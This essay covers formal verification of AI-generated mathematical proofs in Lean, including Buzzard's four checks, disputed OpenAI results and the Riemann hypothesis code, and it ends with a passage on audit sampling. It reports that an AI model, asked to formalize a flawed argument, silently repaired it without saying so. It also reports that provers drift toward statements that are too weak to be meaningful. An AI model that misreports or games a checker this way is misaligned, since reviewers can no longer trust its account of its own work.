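Proof checking still depends on people, but fewer of them read proofs, and a small group of specialists writes kernels, reads the theorems about those kernels and looks for bugs. Most mathematicians can't judge that work, as Benjamin Friedman, a postdoctoral fellow in Montreal, says in Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026). He believes theorems that Lean has verified, but calls this "basically an appeal to authority" and says he doesn't know a result is true until he has studied it and convinced himself.

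He is right that most users take Lean's verdict on authority, but they took the referee's verdict the same way, usually without knowing who the referee was. Lean's code is public, and a skeptic with enough skill can challenge its verdict by writing another checker and running it on the same proof, without any connection to the journal or the author.

That openness depends on being able to run the checks, and the proofs are growing quickly. Mathlib has 2.5 million lines of code, but de Moura mentions a project for a single theorem that has passed 50 million lines, and proposals for libraries of over a billion. He says the current method of exporting a proof to outside kernels does not scale to this size. Lean's developers are working on more compact export files and on ways to recheck only the parts that have changed.

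## Whether the formal statement means what was asked

A kernel checks that a proof establishes a particular formal statement. It has no access to the question that people had in mind, so it can't detect that the statement asks something else. Kevin Buzzard, the mathematician who runs the Xena blog, gives the example of a line of Lean that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem:

`∀ a b c n : ℕ, n ≥ 3 → a^n + b^n ≠ c^n`

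In words, for all natural numbers a, b, c and n, if n is at least 3, then aⁿ + bⁿ is not equal to cⁿ. This is false in Lean, because Lean counts 0 as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean still accepts the statement because it is well formed, but it would not accept a proof of it.

A mistake that makes a formal statement impossible to prove is fairly harmless, since anyone who tries to prove it will fail and probably find out why. A mistake that makes a statement too easy to prove is worse. DeDeo and Duede mention an early attempt to formalize the law of quadratic reciprocity in Isabelle, in which the definition of "prime" was wrong and no number satisfied it. Because the law is about primes, it held trivially, and Isabelle accepted the proof. A prover that writes its own formal statements and keeps trying until one goes through will tend to end up with statements that are too weak, because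 those are the wrong statements that can be proved.

### Buzzard's four questions

In November 2026 Buzzard proposed four questions for anyone who hears that a theorem "is checked in Lean", especially if an AI system wrote the code:

1. Does the formal statement match the informal one?
2. Does the code compile?
3. Does the code prove the theorem as stated?
4. Does the code exploit a bug in the kernel?

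Anyone may rerun a Lean check, but compiling a large proof can take more memory than the person checking it has. When Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at its 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, he put the code in a sandbox, an isolated environment, in case it deleted his files. His computer soon ran out of memory. He recounts on Xena that he told Anthropic he couldn't make any claims about the proof until he saw it compile, and the company lent him a machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

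The third question matters because a file can display one theorem and prove another, or rely on an extra axiom. The comparator tool deals with this. According to its instructions on Reservoir, Lean's package index, the user puts the intended statement in a "challenge" file and the prover's work in a "solution" file, then lists the axioms that the proof may use. De Moura's new command addresses the fourth question by automatically rechecking the proof with several kernels.

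Programs can therefore mostly answer the last three questions, but the first requires someone to compare Lean with prose. Artificial Wasteland's *The Footprint Moved* describes an AI-written website's audit of its own 26 Lean files, which covered all four questions. Two files no longer compiled under the newest version of Lean. After repairs, six kernels accepted everything, but thirteen statements on the site's pages claimed more than the files proved. That count is rough, because AI agents did the reading and the site was auditing itself. Still, nearly all the problems were in the prose, which kernels don't check.

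Some mismatches are obvious. Of the 290 theorems in OpenAI's October release that came with Lean code, Buzzard says around 38 have code that does not state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a problem in algebra that had been open since 1960. The main theorem in its Lean code is Corollary 5.4 of the paper, not the conjecture, though Buzzard calls the corollary an impressive achievement. OpenAI never claimed that the code covered the main theorems, and Buzzard's impression is that the company published before some of the formalizations were complete.

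### How much a person has to read

Fermat's Last Theorem takes one line to state because Mathlib already defines numbers and powers. Other theorems, such as the classification of finite simple groups, need many more definitions. The classification lists the basic building blocks of finite symmetry, which are several infinite families and 26 exceptions called sporadic groups. The company Axiom recently announced a formal proof of it. The file with the statement imports more than 250,000 lines from Tau Ceti, an AI-generated library, and about 5,600 of those lines contain the definitions the statement depends on. Buzzard has not met anyone who claims to have carefully checked the definitions of the sporadic groups. He writes that by far the strongest evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's code proves it.

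This is less circular than it sounds. In its usual form, the theorem is that every finite simple group is on the list. If Tau Ceti had the wrong definition of the Monster, the largest sporadic group, the real Monster would be missing from the list, the theorem would be false, and no proof would exist. So the proof is good evidence that the list is complete. It is no evidence against a definition so loose that it lets in groups that don't belong, because that would only make the theorem easier to prove. Anyone auditing the 5,600 lines should probably look for loose definitions first.

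A formal statement of an open conjecture lacks even this much evidence. A proposed Lean statement of the Hodge conjecture relies on over 10,000 lines of code on top of Mathlib, and there is no proof to test them against.

Kallel and El Louadi measured the 379 to 1 ratio of proofs to statements in ten results that OpenAI published on August 1, 2026. The proofs came to 20.6 megabytes and the statements, which OpenAI had put in separate files, to 55.6 kilobytes. OpenAI also took care to leave no steps missing and to use only the three standard axioms.

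The statement files contain 38 theorems and 218 local definitions, written for this release instead of taken from Mathlib. One result, on the existence of a certain kind of infinite group, needed only three of these definitions. Another, about the difficulty of a computational problem, needed forty, including definitions of a Turing machine and the complexity class NP. Nobody outside OpenAI had used these definitions, so they lacked the testing that Mathlib's get from everyday use. The file for the most disputed result is 223 lines long. Kallel and El Louadi think a reader could get through it in an afternoon, but only if they were fluent in both Lean and a specialized branch of analysis.

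OpenAI's records list the release as "agent-reviewed", meaning an AI system reviewed it. Kallel and El Louadi admit that a person may still have read the statements. File sizes and counts of definitions are also crude measures, since one hard definition can take longer to check than twenty easy ones.

Local definitions could multiply quickly if AI systems formalize whole subjects. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) are optimistic about AI but alarmed by calls to formalize everything as fast as possible. They expect a badly done effort to cause lasting damage, or at best to waste resources.

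### Does the comparison have to end with a person?

The argument that Kallel and El Louadi take from Fetzer implies that no tool can answer the first of Buzzard's questions on its own, even in principle. To compare the formal statement with the question, a program would need a formal version of the question, which would itself need checking against the original. They conclude that this regress always ends with an unaided human judgment.

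The regress shows only that the last step is informal, and that step might still be easy. One way to make it easier is to prove consequences of a definition. Few people can judge a definition of "prime" written in Isabelle, but anyone who remembers school arithmetic can judge whether 2 and 3 should be prime and 4 should not. Trying to prove that 2 is prime would have exposed the faulty definition behind the quadratic reciprocity proof almost at once. Formalizers call this practice stress-testing, and DeDeo and Duede compare it to the small tests that programmers write for their code. They quote a leader of the sphere-packing project who says that stress-testing usually works but isn't foolproof, because some mistakes surface only when somebody tries "something very bizarre or very deep".

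DeDeo and Duede conclude that such tests give inductive evidence, never certainty. They are right, because a wrong definition can pass any finite list of tests. But some tests give much stronger evidence than others. If someone proves that a local definition is equivalent to Mathlib's, everything people have learned from years of using Mathlib's definition carries over. An expert still has to trust Mathlib, but only once, instead of separately for each new release.

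Independent formalizations can help too. Suppose two groups each write Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean without consulting each other, and one of them forgets to exclude zero. They would fail to prove their versions equivalent, and the failure would lead them to the mistake. If the versions agree, either both are right or both groups misread the question in the same way. Two copies of the same AI model are more likely to share a misreading than two strangers are, so their agreement is weaker evidence, just as a second referee adds little by skipping the same lemmas as the first.

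An AI system could also make the final judgment itself. *From Solvers to Research* mentions FormalAlign, a trained model that scores how well a formal statement matches its informal source. The score may save reviewers time, but it does not establish that the meanings are the same. The regress argument does not rule out an AI judge, because its reading of a statement would be an informal judgment like a person's. Someone would have to measure its error rate against careful human readings. An AI judge built from the same model as the prover may miss the same mistakes that the prover makes.

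So checking consequences and cross-checking can't replace the final judgment of whether a formal statement means what was asked, but they can greatly reduce the expertise it takes. Kallel and El Louadi's conclusion is too strong if it means that every formal theorem needs its own specialist.

### The order of quantifiers in Flyspeck

Kallel and El Louadi list six ways a formal statement can differ in meaning from the informal one. These include local definitions, a narrower range of objects than the question intended, and a deliberate reformulation that makes the proof easier. Their clearest documented example is a misplaced quantifier (a phrase such as "for every" or "there is").

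In his work on the Kepler conjecture, Hales showed that the density of a packing inside a ball of radius r is at most π/√18 + c/r, where c is a constant that may depend on the packing. Kallel and El Louadi, citing a 2017 note by N. Scharf on Hales's book about the proof, object that the intended statement needs one constant for all packings. The difference is like that between "everyone has a mother" and "one woman is everyone's mother". A proof of the weaker statement doesn't establish the stronger one, and a kernel can check a proof of either.

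The weaker statement is still enough to answer Kepler's question. For any single packing, c is a fixed number, so c/r shrinks to zero as the ball grows, and the overall density can't exceed π/√18. A constant that works for every packing would also show how large the ball must be before the bound becomes tight. The objection correctly describes what Hales proved, but it doesn't undermine his answer to Kepler. The argument that the weaker statement is enough takes only a few lines, but someone had to make it outside the formal proof.

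### The dispute over Connes's rigidity conjecture

The hardest of the August 2026 results to settle in public was a counterexample to a conjecture that Alain Connes made in the early 1980s. Mathematicians can turn an infinite group into an analytic object called its von Neumann algebra, and very different groups can produce the same algebra. Weisstein explains in *Connes's Rigidity Conjecture* that Connes expected this never to happen for countable groups that meet two conditions. One is Kazhdan's property (T), a form of rigidity. The other is the infinite conjugacy class (ICC) condition, which requires every element x except the identity to have infinitely many conjugates gxg⁻¹.

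OpenAI's proof constructs different groups with the same algebra. Within a day, a critique appeared claiming that these groups do not satisfy the ICC condition. Its abstract, which theHigherGeometer (2026) quoted on Mastodon on September 13, describes tracing the construction through 37,000 lines of Lean and formalizing two separate objections. Kallel and El Louadi report that a mathematician at OpenAI rebutted the critique and that commentators found an apparent error in its group theory. The critique looked machine-generated, and the institution named on it seemed to exist only as a website. Some people asked language models which side was right. At the end of August, Kallel and El Louadi considered the dispute unresolved.

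Their own reading of the formal statement does more to resolve it than they acknowledge. They found that the statement includes the ICC condition and defines it in the standard way. Lean and a second kernel both accepted a proof that OpenAI's groups satisfy that condition. If the critique were right about the same groups, Lean would have accepted a false statement, which is unlikely to happen by accident because the kernel bugs of that summer took deliberate effort to exploit. The critique is much more likely to be about something other than the groups in the Lean proof. Its own Lean code doesn't change this, because that code also proves only what its formal statements express.

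Other definitions in the file did leave questions for an expert. Property (T) concerns the ways a group can act on Hilbert spaces, which may have infinitely many dimensions. Lean sorts such objects into levels called universes, and OpenAI's definition considers only Hilbert spaces in the same universe as the group. Kallel and El Louadi flag this without deciding whether it matters. It doesn't matter for a countable group, because if property (T) fails in some large space, it also fails in a smaller part built from countably many vectors, which fits in the lowest universe.

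The best evidence comes from outside OpenAI. Zhou (2026), in *ICC property (T) groups without W*-superrigidity*, gives a different counterexample. Zhou found it with help from GPT-5.6 Sol and had drafted the paper by July 27, before OpenAI's announcement. Lean checked only selected parts, but the paper is a conventional proof for human readers, and Zhou takes responsibility for all of it. The paper also explains why both counterexamples work. Each group combines a commutative group D with another group H that acts on it. The algebra depends on how H moves the points of a space associated with D, but not on how those points are added. Two groups can therefore differ in their addition and still have the same algebra. In OpenAI's basic example, one group contains elements of order four, which return to the identity after four steps and no sooner, while the other contains none, so they can't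 be the same group.

Zhou describes OpenAI's groups as a valid counterexample without reservation, and Weisstein writes in the MathWorld encyclopedia that OpenAI disproved the conjecture. The conjecture is false, and would still be false if OpenAI's construction had a flaw.

Kallel and El Louadi contrast the August results with the unit distance counterexample of May, which five mathematicians explained on the day of its release. But a specialist explained at least one of the August results within days. Thom (2026), in *On the existence of non-sofic groups*, recalls receiving emails on August 1 about OpenAI's construction of a non-sofic group, one that finite permutations can't approximate. The proof relied heavily on Thom's work with Gábor Kun, and he soon posted an explanation of its ideas on the website MathOverflow. This was also one of the results with only three local definitions, so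 both its statement and its argument were unusually easy for someone with Thom's expertise to judge.

### Two questions about the Navier–Stokes proof

In September 2026 OpenAI proved that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, can "blow up" and produce infinite speeds. The company released a written paper and a Lean proof, and the written argument came first. According to OpenAI, as quoted by the blogger Simon Willison, the agents reached their solution on September 5, and GPT-6 Astra then took 17 more hours to formalize it. Scientific American wrote that certification in Lean "all but guarantees" that the proof is correct.

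That description fits the theorem but not the paper. In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) accept that the Lean code shows that the theorem is correct, but deny that the Lean proof is a faithful translation of the written one. They make no claim about whether the written proof is right.

They first show with a small example that a valid Lean proof can differ from the argument it was meant to formalize. The expression x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. They gave GPT-6 Astra a bad proof of this, which factors the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)². At x = 0 that product is −1, while the expression is 1. When they asked the model to turn the argument into Lean, it silently used the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and produced a valid proof. An AI system that works until Lean accepts something has an incentive to repair or replace a bad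 argument, and the usual test for success doesn't require it to mention the change.

In the Navier–Stokes proof, Bastounis and colleagues found two places where the paper and the Lean code differ. One is in Lemma 8.6, which is about undoing a certain kind of derivative of a function F. The paper bounds the first m derivatives of the result using m + 4 derivatives of F, but the closest theorem in the Lean code needs m + 5. The Lean version is weaker, so it does not establish the paper's estimate.

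In this case a reader can check the paper's claim by hand. F can be written as a sum of waves, where |k| is the size of a wave's frequency. Taking m derivatives multiplies each wave by at most about |k|ᵐ, and undoing the derivative adds at most one more factor of |k|. A bound on m + 4 derivatives of F limits the original wave to about 1/|k|ᵐ⁺⁴. Together these give a bound of about 1/|k|³. In two dimensions the sum over all frequencies is finite for any power greater than 2, so four extra derivatives are enough. The Lean proof used a sum with a fourth power instead, which requires one more derivative, and it still reached the final theorem.

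The other mismatch is more serious and concerns the proof that two solutions with the same starting point are equal. The paper bounds a term involving pressure by the size of the difference between the solutions' velocities. The Lean bound also depends on how quickly that difference varies from place to place, and its proof uses other inequalities. Neither bound follows easily from the other, so a mathematician who used the paper's pressure estimate in new work would be relying on an argument that Lean has not checked.

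Bastounis and colleagues also argue that translating mathematical prose faithfully is, in general, harder than the halting problem, which is to decide whether any given program will ever stop. No program can do that in every case. This rules out a method that works on every text, but it is little guide to how hard a particular paper is to translate. GPT-6 Astra took about three minutes to describe each mismatch once the researchers had pointed it to the right passage, though they took much longer to check its answers by hand.

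The smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture held that any smooth four-dimensional space with the topology of a sphere is also a sphere in the stricter sense needed for calculus. *The smooth 4d Poincaré conjecture is apparently false!* (Morrison, 2026) describes OpenAI's newest result in topology, which disproves the conjecture in two ways. One proof uses objects called monopoles and has a Lean version. The other uses "lasagna modules", which Kim Morrison helped to invent, and has no Lean version.

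The theorem is secure either way, but the monopole proof provides no evidence that the lasagna argument works. Asking an AI system for any Lean proof of the theorem wouldn't provide any, since the system could return the monopole proof. Morrison has instead started a blueprint, a list of the intermediate results that the lasagna argument needs, and has invited people to point their AI systems at it. Each result on the list needs its own formal proof. Morrison has also asked mathematicians who know the subject to correct the list itself.

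## Certification without understanding

Levent Alpöge released his proof of the Riemann hypothesis on November 20, 2026, as Lean code, without a written argument. The code established that the hypothesis is true, but no one, including Alpöge, could explain why it is true from beginning to end.

Bernhard Riemann proposed his hypothesis in 1859. It concerns the points where the zeta function, which encodes the prime numbers, equals zero. Some of these zeros are the negative even numbers −2, −4, −6 and so on. The hypothesis is that all the other zeros are complex numbers with real part 1/2, which puts them on one vertical line, the critical line. This would limit how unevenly the primes can be spread. A standard formula predicts about 78,628 primes below a million, and the actual number is 78,498. The hypothesis implies that the error never grows much faster than the square root of the number,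 which here is 1,000.

### Seventeen million lines checked within a day

According to Maier, the release contains 175,187 files, with about 17 million lines, some 819,000 theorems and lemmas, and no comments. Alpöge and Claude had also drafted a prose version, but it ran to more than 250,000 pages and Alpöge decided not to publish it. He wrote that he had not yet mastered large parts of the argument. The mathematician Thomas Bloom said the page count surprised him more than the claim did.

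The statement is tiny by comparison. Alpöge used the definition already in Mathlib, which states that if the zeta function is zero at a complex number s, and s is not 1 or one of −2, −4, −6 and so on, then the real part of s is 1/2. The release also proves the same thing for Dirichlet L-functions, which are related to the zeta function and govern the primes in sequences such as 3, 7, 11, 15 and so on.

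Sutherland logged the checks as they finished on the day of the release. The code had compiled by 16:43 UTC, and about an hour and a half later Lean's kernel had accepted every file. The exported proof, which outside checkers read, takes up 62 gigabytes. The independent checker nanoda checked it in 28 minutes on 80 processor threads, and con-leche, the checker with a consistency proof, took just over three minutes on 64. Older copies of con-leche and con-ron neither accepted nor rejected the proof, because they did not support one of its data types.

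On November 21, the Lean and Mathlib communities declared "full confidence" in the proof in a joint statement on the Lean community blog. They answered Buzzard's four questions. Dozens of people had compiled the code and obtained the same exported file, and two separate tools had confirmed that it proves Mathlib's version of the hypothesis. The communities did not try to explain the proof, but wrote that they looked forward to others doing so.

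The statement lists Lean's official kernel among the programs that had accepted the exported proof. But Maier reports that in the public runs on November 22, the official kernel was still checking that file, although it had already accepted the modules individually. This hardly affects the verdict, since several independent kernels had accepted the whole file by then.

Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, recounts that Ravi Vakil of Stanford posted a second claimed proof on the same day, a 940-page draft that Alessandro Masullo had written without AI. The mathematician Brian Conrad had been reading it for months. About eight hours after posting it, Vakil added that several people had reported problems, found with the help of AI models. Months of reading had not settled whether Masullo's draft, which was written for people to read, was right, whereas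 the correctness of Alpöge's unreadable proof was settled in a day.

### A shorter proof and the first explanations

Volunteers tried to shrink the 17 million lines by deleting whatever the final theorems did not use. Jay (2026), in *刚刚，黎曼猜想证明代码暴砍了99.5%！只剩7.6万行*, reports that this could remove only about 8% of the code, and that the trimmed version never compiled. The final argument makes up 6.6% of the code. Most of the rest builds tools that the argument needs, including well-established theories that were missing from Mathlib.

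Rewriting worked much better than deleting, because it can replace a long argument with a short one. On November 25, Luke Sernau of Anthropic, with colleagues and Claude, released a new version in two editions. The compact edition has about 76,000 lines, less than half a percent of the original. The other has about 300,000 lines, including documentation and guides for human readers. The compact edition builds in one or two hours on an ordinary computer, whereas the original took 21 hours on a powerful server. Rubinstein (2026) reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that six kernels had accepted the compact edition by the next day, and that its five theorems are identical to Alpöge's.

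Jay estimates that 76,000 lines would make fewer than 1,300 pages of prose at the original ratio of pages to lines. People do read books that long. The estimate is probably too low, since code written to be as short as possible packs more into each line.

Mathematicians can already describe the strategy. Maier explains that the proof derives from Stepanov's method, which proved a version of the hypothesis for curves over finite fields. That method uses polynomials that vanish to a high order, as x³ does at zero, and these have no obvious counterpart for whole numbers. Alpöge credits Claude with the decisive substitute, a long chain of operations called theta lifts.

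*The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), an illustrated guide, divides the argument into three steps:

1. A certain weighted sum over the primes stays below roughly √x throughout stretches of the number line that start as far out as one likes. The theta lifts are part of this step.
2. A zero to the right of the critical line would push the sum above that bound somewhere in such a stretch, so no such zero exists.
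3. The zeros are symmetric about the critical line, so there are none to the left of it either, apart from −2, −4, −6 and so on.

The last two steps are well understood, and nearly all the difficulty is in the first. Attempts to write the proof out for people have also failed to complete that step. Rubinstein posted a 164-page draft on November 21, written with three AI systems, and replaced it a day later with a 265-page version. The longer draft derives the hypothesis from one main inequality and two supporting estimates. It proves the estimates from published theorems, but only reduces the inequality to thirteen further hypotheses, none of which it proves outright. Many of the added pages set out this reduction, so the draft is longer partly because it explains more clearly what is missing.

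*The Riemann Hypothesis for humans* (Holtz, 2026), published on December 2, gives a much shorter derivation that builds on Sernau's simplification and Rubinstein's draft. It omits the proof of the key arithmetic bound.

Lean's check of the final theorem does not fill these gaps. Rubinstein's thirteen hypotheses restate parts of the argument in classical language, and one of them could be slightly wrong even though the Riemann hypothesis is true. Similarly, OpenAI's Navier–Stokes paper contains estimates that its Lean code does not establish. Someone has to prove each of Rubinstein's hypotheses or match it to a lemma in the code.

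People are trying to understand the proof. According to Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, Thorne's talk about it packed the Cambridge mathematics department's lecture theater.

### The unit distance counterexample

The reception of an AI result from six months earlier was very different. In 1946 Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. In a square grid with a spacing of 1, each point has four neighbors at distance 1, which makes about 2n pairs. With a spacing of 1/5, each point away from the edge is at distance 1 from twelve others, which are either five steps away along one axis or three steps along one axis and four along the other. That makes about 6n pairs. With well-chosen spacings the number grows slightly faster than n, and Erdős conjectured that no arrangement could do much better.

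An OpenAI model disproved this in May 2026, and the five mathematicians who had worked through its argument published a short version of it the same day. Other people could therefore rely on five named experts who knew why the result was true. For the Riemann hypothesis, they could rely on several kernels and a statement from people who had checked the code without understanding the proof.

Using AI doesn't by itself make a proof opaque. On November 20 Alpöge also released two results about blowup in fluids, written with colleagues and a great deal of AI help. Tao (2026), in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, ranks the day's three results by how "digested" they were. The proof for the Euler equations, which was readable, came first, followed by the Navier–Stokes proof, which had a clear strategy but still needed proper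 writing. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis came last.

A short certificate can be opaque too. The Jacobian conjecture was that a polynomial map can be reversed if a certain determinant, calculated from its derivatives, is a nonzero constant. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) records an explicit counterexample in three dimensions, which Alpöge found with an earlier Claude model. To check it, a reader computes the determinant and confirms that two different points have the same output. This is the same kind of check as multiplying Jevons's two factors. The calculation proves the conjecture false, but a reader could finish it with no idea why such a map exists or how to find another.

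### What proofs are for

*The fall of the theorem economy* (Bessis, 2026) quotes the geometer William Thurston: "The product of mathematics is clarity and understanding. Not theorems, by themselves." In a 1994 essay, Thurston wrote that mathematicians succeed when their work helps people think more clearly about mathematics, and that they have no quota of theorems to fill.

Bessis, a former research mathematician, supports this with his own work. One of the theorems he is proudest of was easy to prove once he had the right definitions. The hard part was sensing that such a theorem should exist and finding a language to state it in. He later used one of those definitions to settle a well-known conjecture, and other people built on the language in a 700-page book. If he had been judged by a list of proved theorems, he would have received the most credit for the conjecture, though he thinks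 the definitions were the better mathematics.

Tao divides the path from an open problem to a textbook into five stages. Someone finds a proof, someone verifies it, and someone writes it up clearly. Other mathematicians then digest the result and accept it into their own work. Finally it becomes part of the standard theory, often with a better proof than the original. AI has greatly accelerated the first two stages and has a mixed record on the third. Tao thinks the last stage is the slowest and most valuable, and the one AI can speed up least. In August 2026 he warned that mathematicians might soon face a verified proof of a major result that nobody understood well enough to explain, and such a proof appeared three months later.

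Until recently, solving a famous problem almost always meant understanding it, so mathematicians could reward solutions and get understanding too. Tao expects this to stop working once AI companies aim directly at solutions. He cites Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target.

On September 11, 2026, three days after OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes proof, Tao and 24 other Fields medallists made the same complaint in a declaration, *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. They accepted that AI can now solve major problems, but objected to companies using famous problems as benchmarks. They said this harms mathematics because solving a problem is only a proxy for the real goal, which is understanding. A better kernel would not address their objection, because they were not disputing whether the theorems are true.

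### Whether an unreadable proof is a proof

In *After Math*, the philosophers De Toffoli and Duede (2026) distinguish a logical proof, which a machine can check without understanding it, from an intelligible one, which contains ideas that people can grasp, share and reuse. They argue that a genuine proof has to be both. On their account, OpenAI's Lean code for Navier–Stokes made a real contribution by securing certainty, but it gave mathematicians an answer and not yet a solution. They quote the Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a million dollars for the problem, as saying that a proof matters because it gives "not only certitude, but also understanding."

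They also apply the standard in the other direction, including to Thurston's own work. In the 1970s he announced a theorem about three-dimensional spaces that contained a great insight, but the published proofs were incomplete. Arthur Jaffe and Frank Quinn complained in 1993 that such an announcement can become a roadblock, because others can't rely on the result or get credit for completing its proof.

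De Toffoli and Duede argue in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* that mathematicians value proofs partly because a proof gives them a reason to believe a theorem without relying on anyone's authority. In principle, readers can check the proof for themselves.

This is the weaker half of De Toffoli and Duede's case. Very few people could check Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem on their own, while anyone with a large enough computer can rerun the checks on Alpöge's code without trusting him or Anthropic. Lean users have to trust the kernels, but not the prover. De Toffoli and Duede have a much stronger case about explanation, which the code lacks.

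Part of the disagreement is over the word "proof". People who accept their definition, which requires a proof to be intelligible, and people who reject it can agree on all the facts: the Riemann hypothesis is true, the evidence for it is about as strong as evidence gets, and nobody can yet explain the whole argument. Their definition also makes it hard to say when a proof exists, because intelligibility comes in degrees and depends on the reader. For example, it is unclear whether the hypothesis was unproved on November 20 and half-proved on December 2.

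*The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* (Gamburd, 2026) avoids this difficulty by ranking proofs by how much of them a person has followed. The proofs of the four-color theorem and the Kepler conjecture needed computers, but people devised their strategies and could explain them to one another. Gamburd objects to proofs that no one could follow in a lifetime. He expects AI systems to produce such proofs because their training rewards proofs that pass the checker and gives no extra reward for legibility.

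The original 17 million lines look like exactly what he feared, but a version with 76,000 lines appeared five days later. A system trained only to satisfy a checker may produce a hugely bloated proof, but people can then ask for a shorter one and have the kernel check it. Making a proof readable can therefore be a separate task, which supports the opposing view that a certified theorem is already knowledge and understanding can come afterwards. According to Torres, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson expects the proof to stand, because a Lean certificate is the strongest check available, and expects distilling its ideas to take years. In Quanta Magazine, Konstantin Kakaes likewise predicted that mathematicians would probably accept the proof before anyone understood it.

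When a proof has a certificate, readers also know that the effort of understanding it won't be wasted. The mathematicians who studied Mochizuki's papers had no such assurance.

But the Riemann hypothesis is the most favorable case for this view. More than a hundred volunteers worked on the code, and people packed a lecture theater to hear about it. Most results get no such attention. Tao notes that sites such as the database of Erdős's problems already hold dozens of AI-written proofs, and that no expert has volunteered to vouch for a substantial number of them. Some of the people who submitted proofs have said they are not qualified to judge them. Understanding these results may be possible in principle and still not happen, because there are too few readers.

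### When a certificate is enough

A user who depends only on the truth of a precise statement needs only certification. In 1984 Guy Robin proved that the Riemann hypothesis is true exactly when the divisors of every whole number n above 5,040 add up to less than 1.781 × n × ln(ln n), where 1.781 is a rounded constant. For n = 10,080, for example, the divisors add up to 39,312 and the limit is about 39,878. Maier reports that volunteers combined Alpöge's proof with an existing formalization of this equivalence, and that Lean's tools accepted the result. This gave them a theorem about every whole number above 5,040, even though nobody could explain the proof they started from.

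Computer programs can rely on the theorem in the same way. In the 1970s Gary Miller devised a test for prime numbers that is always correct if the generalized Riemann hypothesis for Dirichlet L-functions holds. To test a number n, it repeats a simple calculation for every starting value up to about 2(ln n)², or about 106,000 times for a 100-digit number. Someone who runs the test needs the hypothesis to be true, but understanding the theta lifts would not make the answer more accurate.

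The certificate is much less help with a slightly different question. Alpöge's theorem covers Dirichlet L-functions, but some results in number theory depend on the corresponding hypothesis for other functions. Alpöge expects the method to extend to some of these functions. To judge whether he is right, or where the method would fail, a person or an AI system must know what each part of the argument is for.

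Klowden and Tao (2026), in *Mathematical Methods and Human Thought in the Age of AI*, describe a good proof as having a causal narrative that shows which parts matter most, which are new and which are routine. Readers use this narrative to judge how the argument might carry over to other settings and whether a mistake is fatal, since an argument with a clear strategy can often survive a wrong sign. Lean catches such errors, so readers have less need of the narrative to assess mistakes, but Lean doesn't help them judge how the argument might apply elsewhere.

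Understanding a proof also helps people notice that they have formalized the wrong statement. Isabelle accepted the proof of quadratic reciprocity whose definition of "prime" excluded every number, but anyone who tried to follow the argument would have seen that it was suspiciously easy and never used any property of remainders. This is a reason to read at least an outline of a certified proof, particularly if its definitions are new.

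A certificate doesn't help when a claim has no formal statement. A patient who asks an AI system whether to have an operation can't check the answer with a proof kernel, and neither can a government that asks for a forecast. They have to follow the reasons themselves, find someone who can, or rely on the system's track record. Even in mathematics, nobody has formalized in Lean what makes a result interesting enough to publish.

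## Audit sampling and materiality

No proof kernel can check whether the goods on a company's balance sheet are in its warehouse. Someone has to go and look, and a large company has too many goods, invoices and payments for anyone to check them all. Auditors therefore check a small sample and draw a conclusion about the rest. This works for accounts because a small error usually does little harm, whereas one wrong step in an ordinary proof can leave the theorem unproved.

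### What an audit promises

The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) sets the standards for audits of companies listed in the United States. Many other places, including Ireland and Hong Kong, have adopted the International Standards on Auditing (ISAs), which treat sampling in much the same way.

A company's managers prepare its accounts, so they are the prover. The auditor is the checker, and gives an opinion on whether the accounts are fair "in all material respects". *Auditing Standards of the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board* requires the auditor to obtain *reasonable assurance* that the accounts contain no material misstatement, whether from error or fraud. Reasonable assurance is a high level of assurance, but not certainty.

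The PCAOB's *AS 2315*, the American standard on sampling, explains why auditors may accept some uncertainty. They weigh the time and money needed to examine everything against the harm that a wrong conclusion could do. If the harm is too great to justify any uncertainty, they must examine all the data, but this is seldom the case.

An auditor starts by studying the company to find out where misstatements are most likely, and decides how large a misstatement would have to be to matter. They then test the company's *controls*, which are its safeguards against error, such as a rule that a manager must approve every payment. Next they compare a sample of the records with outside evidence, for example by asking customers to confirm what they owe. They use the errors in the sample to estimate the errors in the records they did not examine. If the estimate is low enough, they give a clean opinion.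 Otherwise, they can do more tests or ask the managers to investigate and correct the accounts.

These rules change slowly. AS 2315 dates from 1983, although an amendment to one of its paragraphs takes effect on December 15, 2026. In August, the board that writes the international standards proposed changes to three of them, but not to those on materiality and sampling (IAASB, 2026).

### How large a misstatement has to be

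A misstatement is *material* if it could reasonably be expected to influence the decisions that people make using the accounts. That is the definition in ISA 320, which Hong Kong has adopted as HKICPA's *Materiality in Planning and Performing an Audit* (2009). American auditors use the Supreme Court's definition, under which a fact is material if a reasonable investor would probably have thought that it significantly altered the "total mix" of information. Both definitions depend on what would matter to someone reading the accounts, and neither sets a numerical threshold.

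The auditor needs a materiality threshold to plan the work, and often starts with a percentage. HKICPA gives the examples of 5% of pre-tax profit for a manufacturer and 1% of revenue or expenses for a non-profit, and adds that higher or lower percentages may be right in other circumstances.

Suppose a manufacturer reports a pre-tax profit of $14 million, and the auditor sets materiality at 5% of that, or $700,000. The auditor then sets a smaller limit for each account, called the *tolerable misstatement*, because errors that are each below $700,000 can together exceed it. Errors of $300,000 in three accounts, for example, would add up to $900,000. For the money that customers owe the company, the limit might be $500,000.

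### The audit risk model

*Audit risk* is the risk that the auditor gives a clean opinion on accounts that contain a material misstatement. For this to happen, a misstatement has to arise, the company's controls have to miss it, and the auditor's tests have to miss it too. The standard model multiplies the three risks:

audit risk = inherent risk × control risk × detection risk

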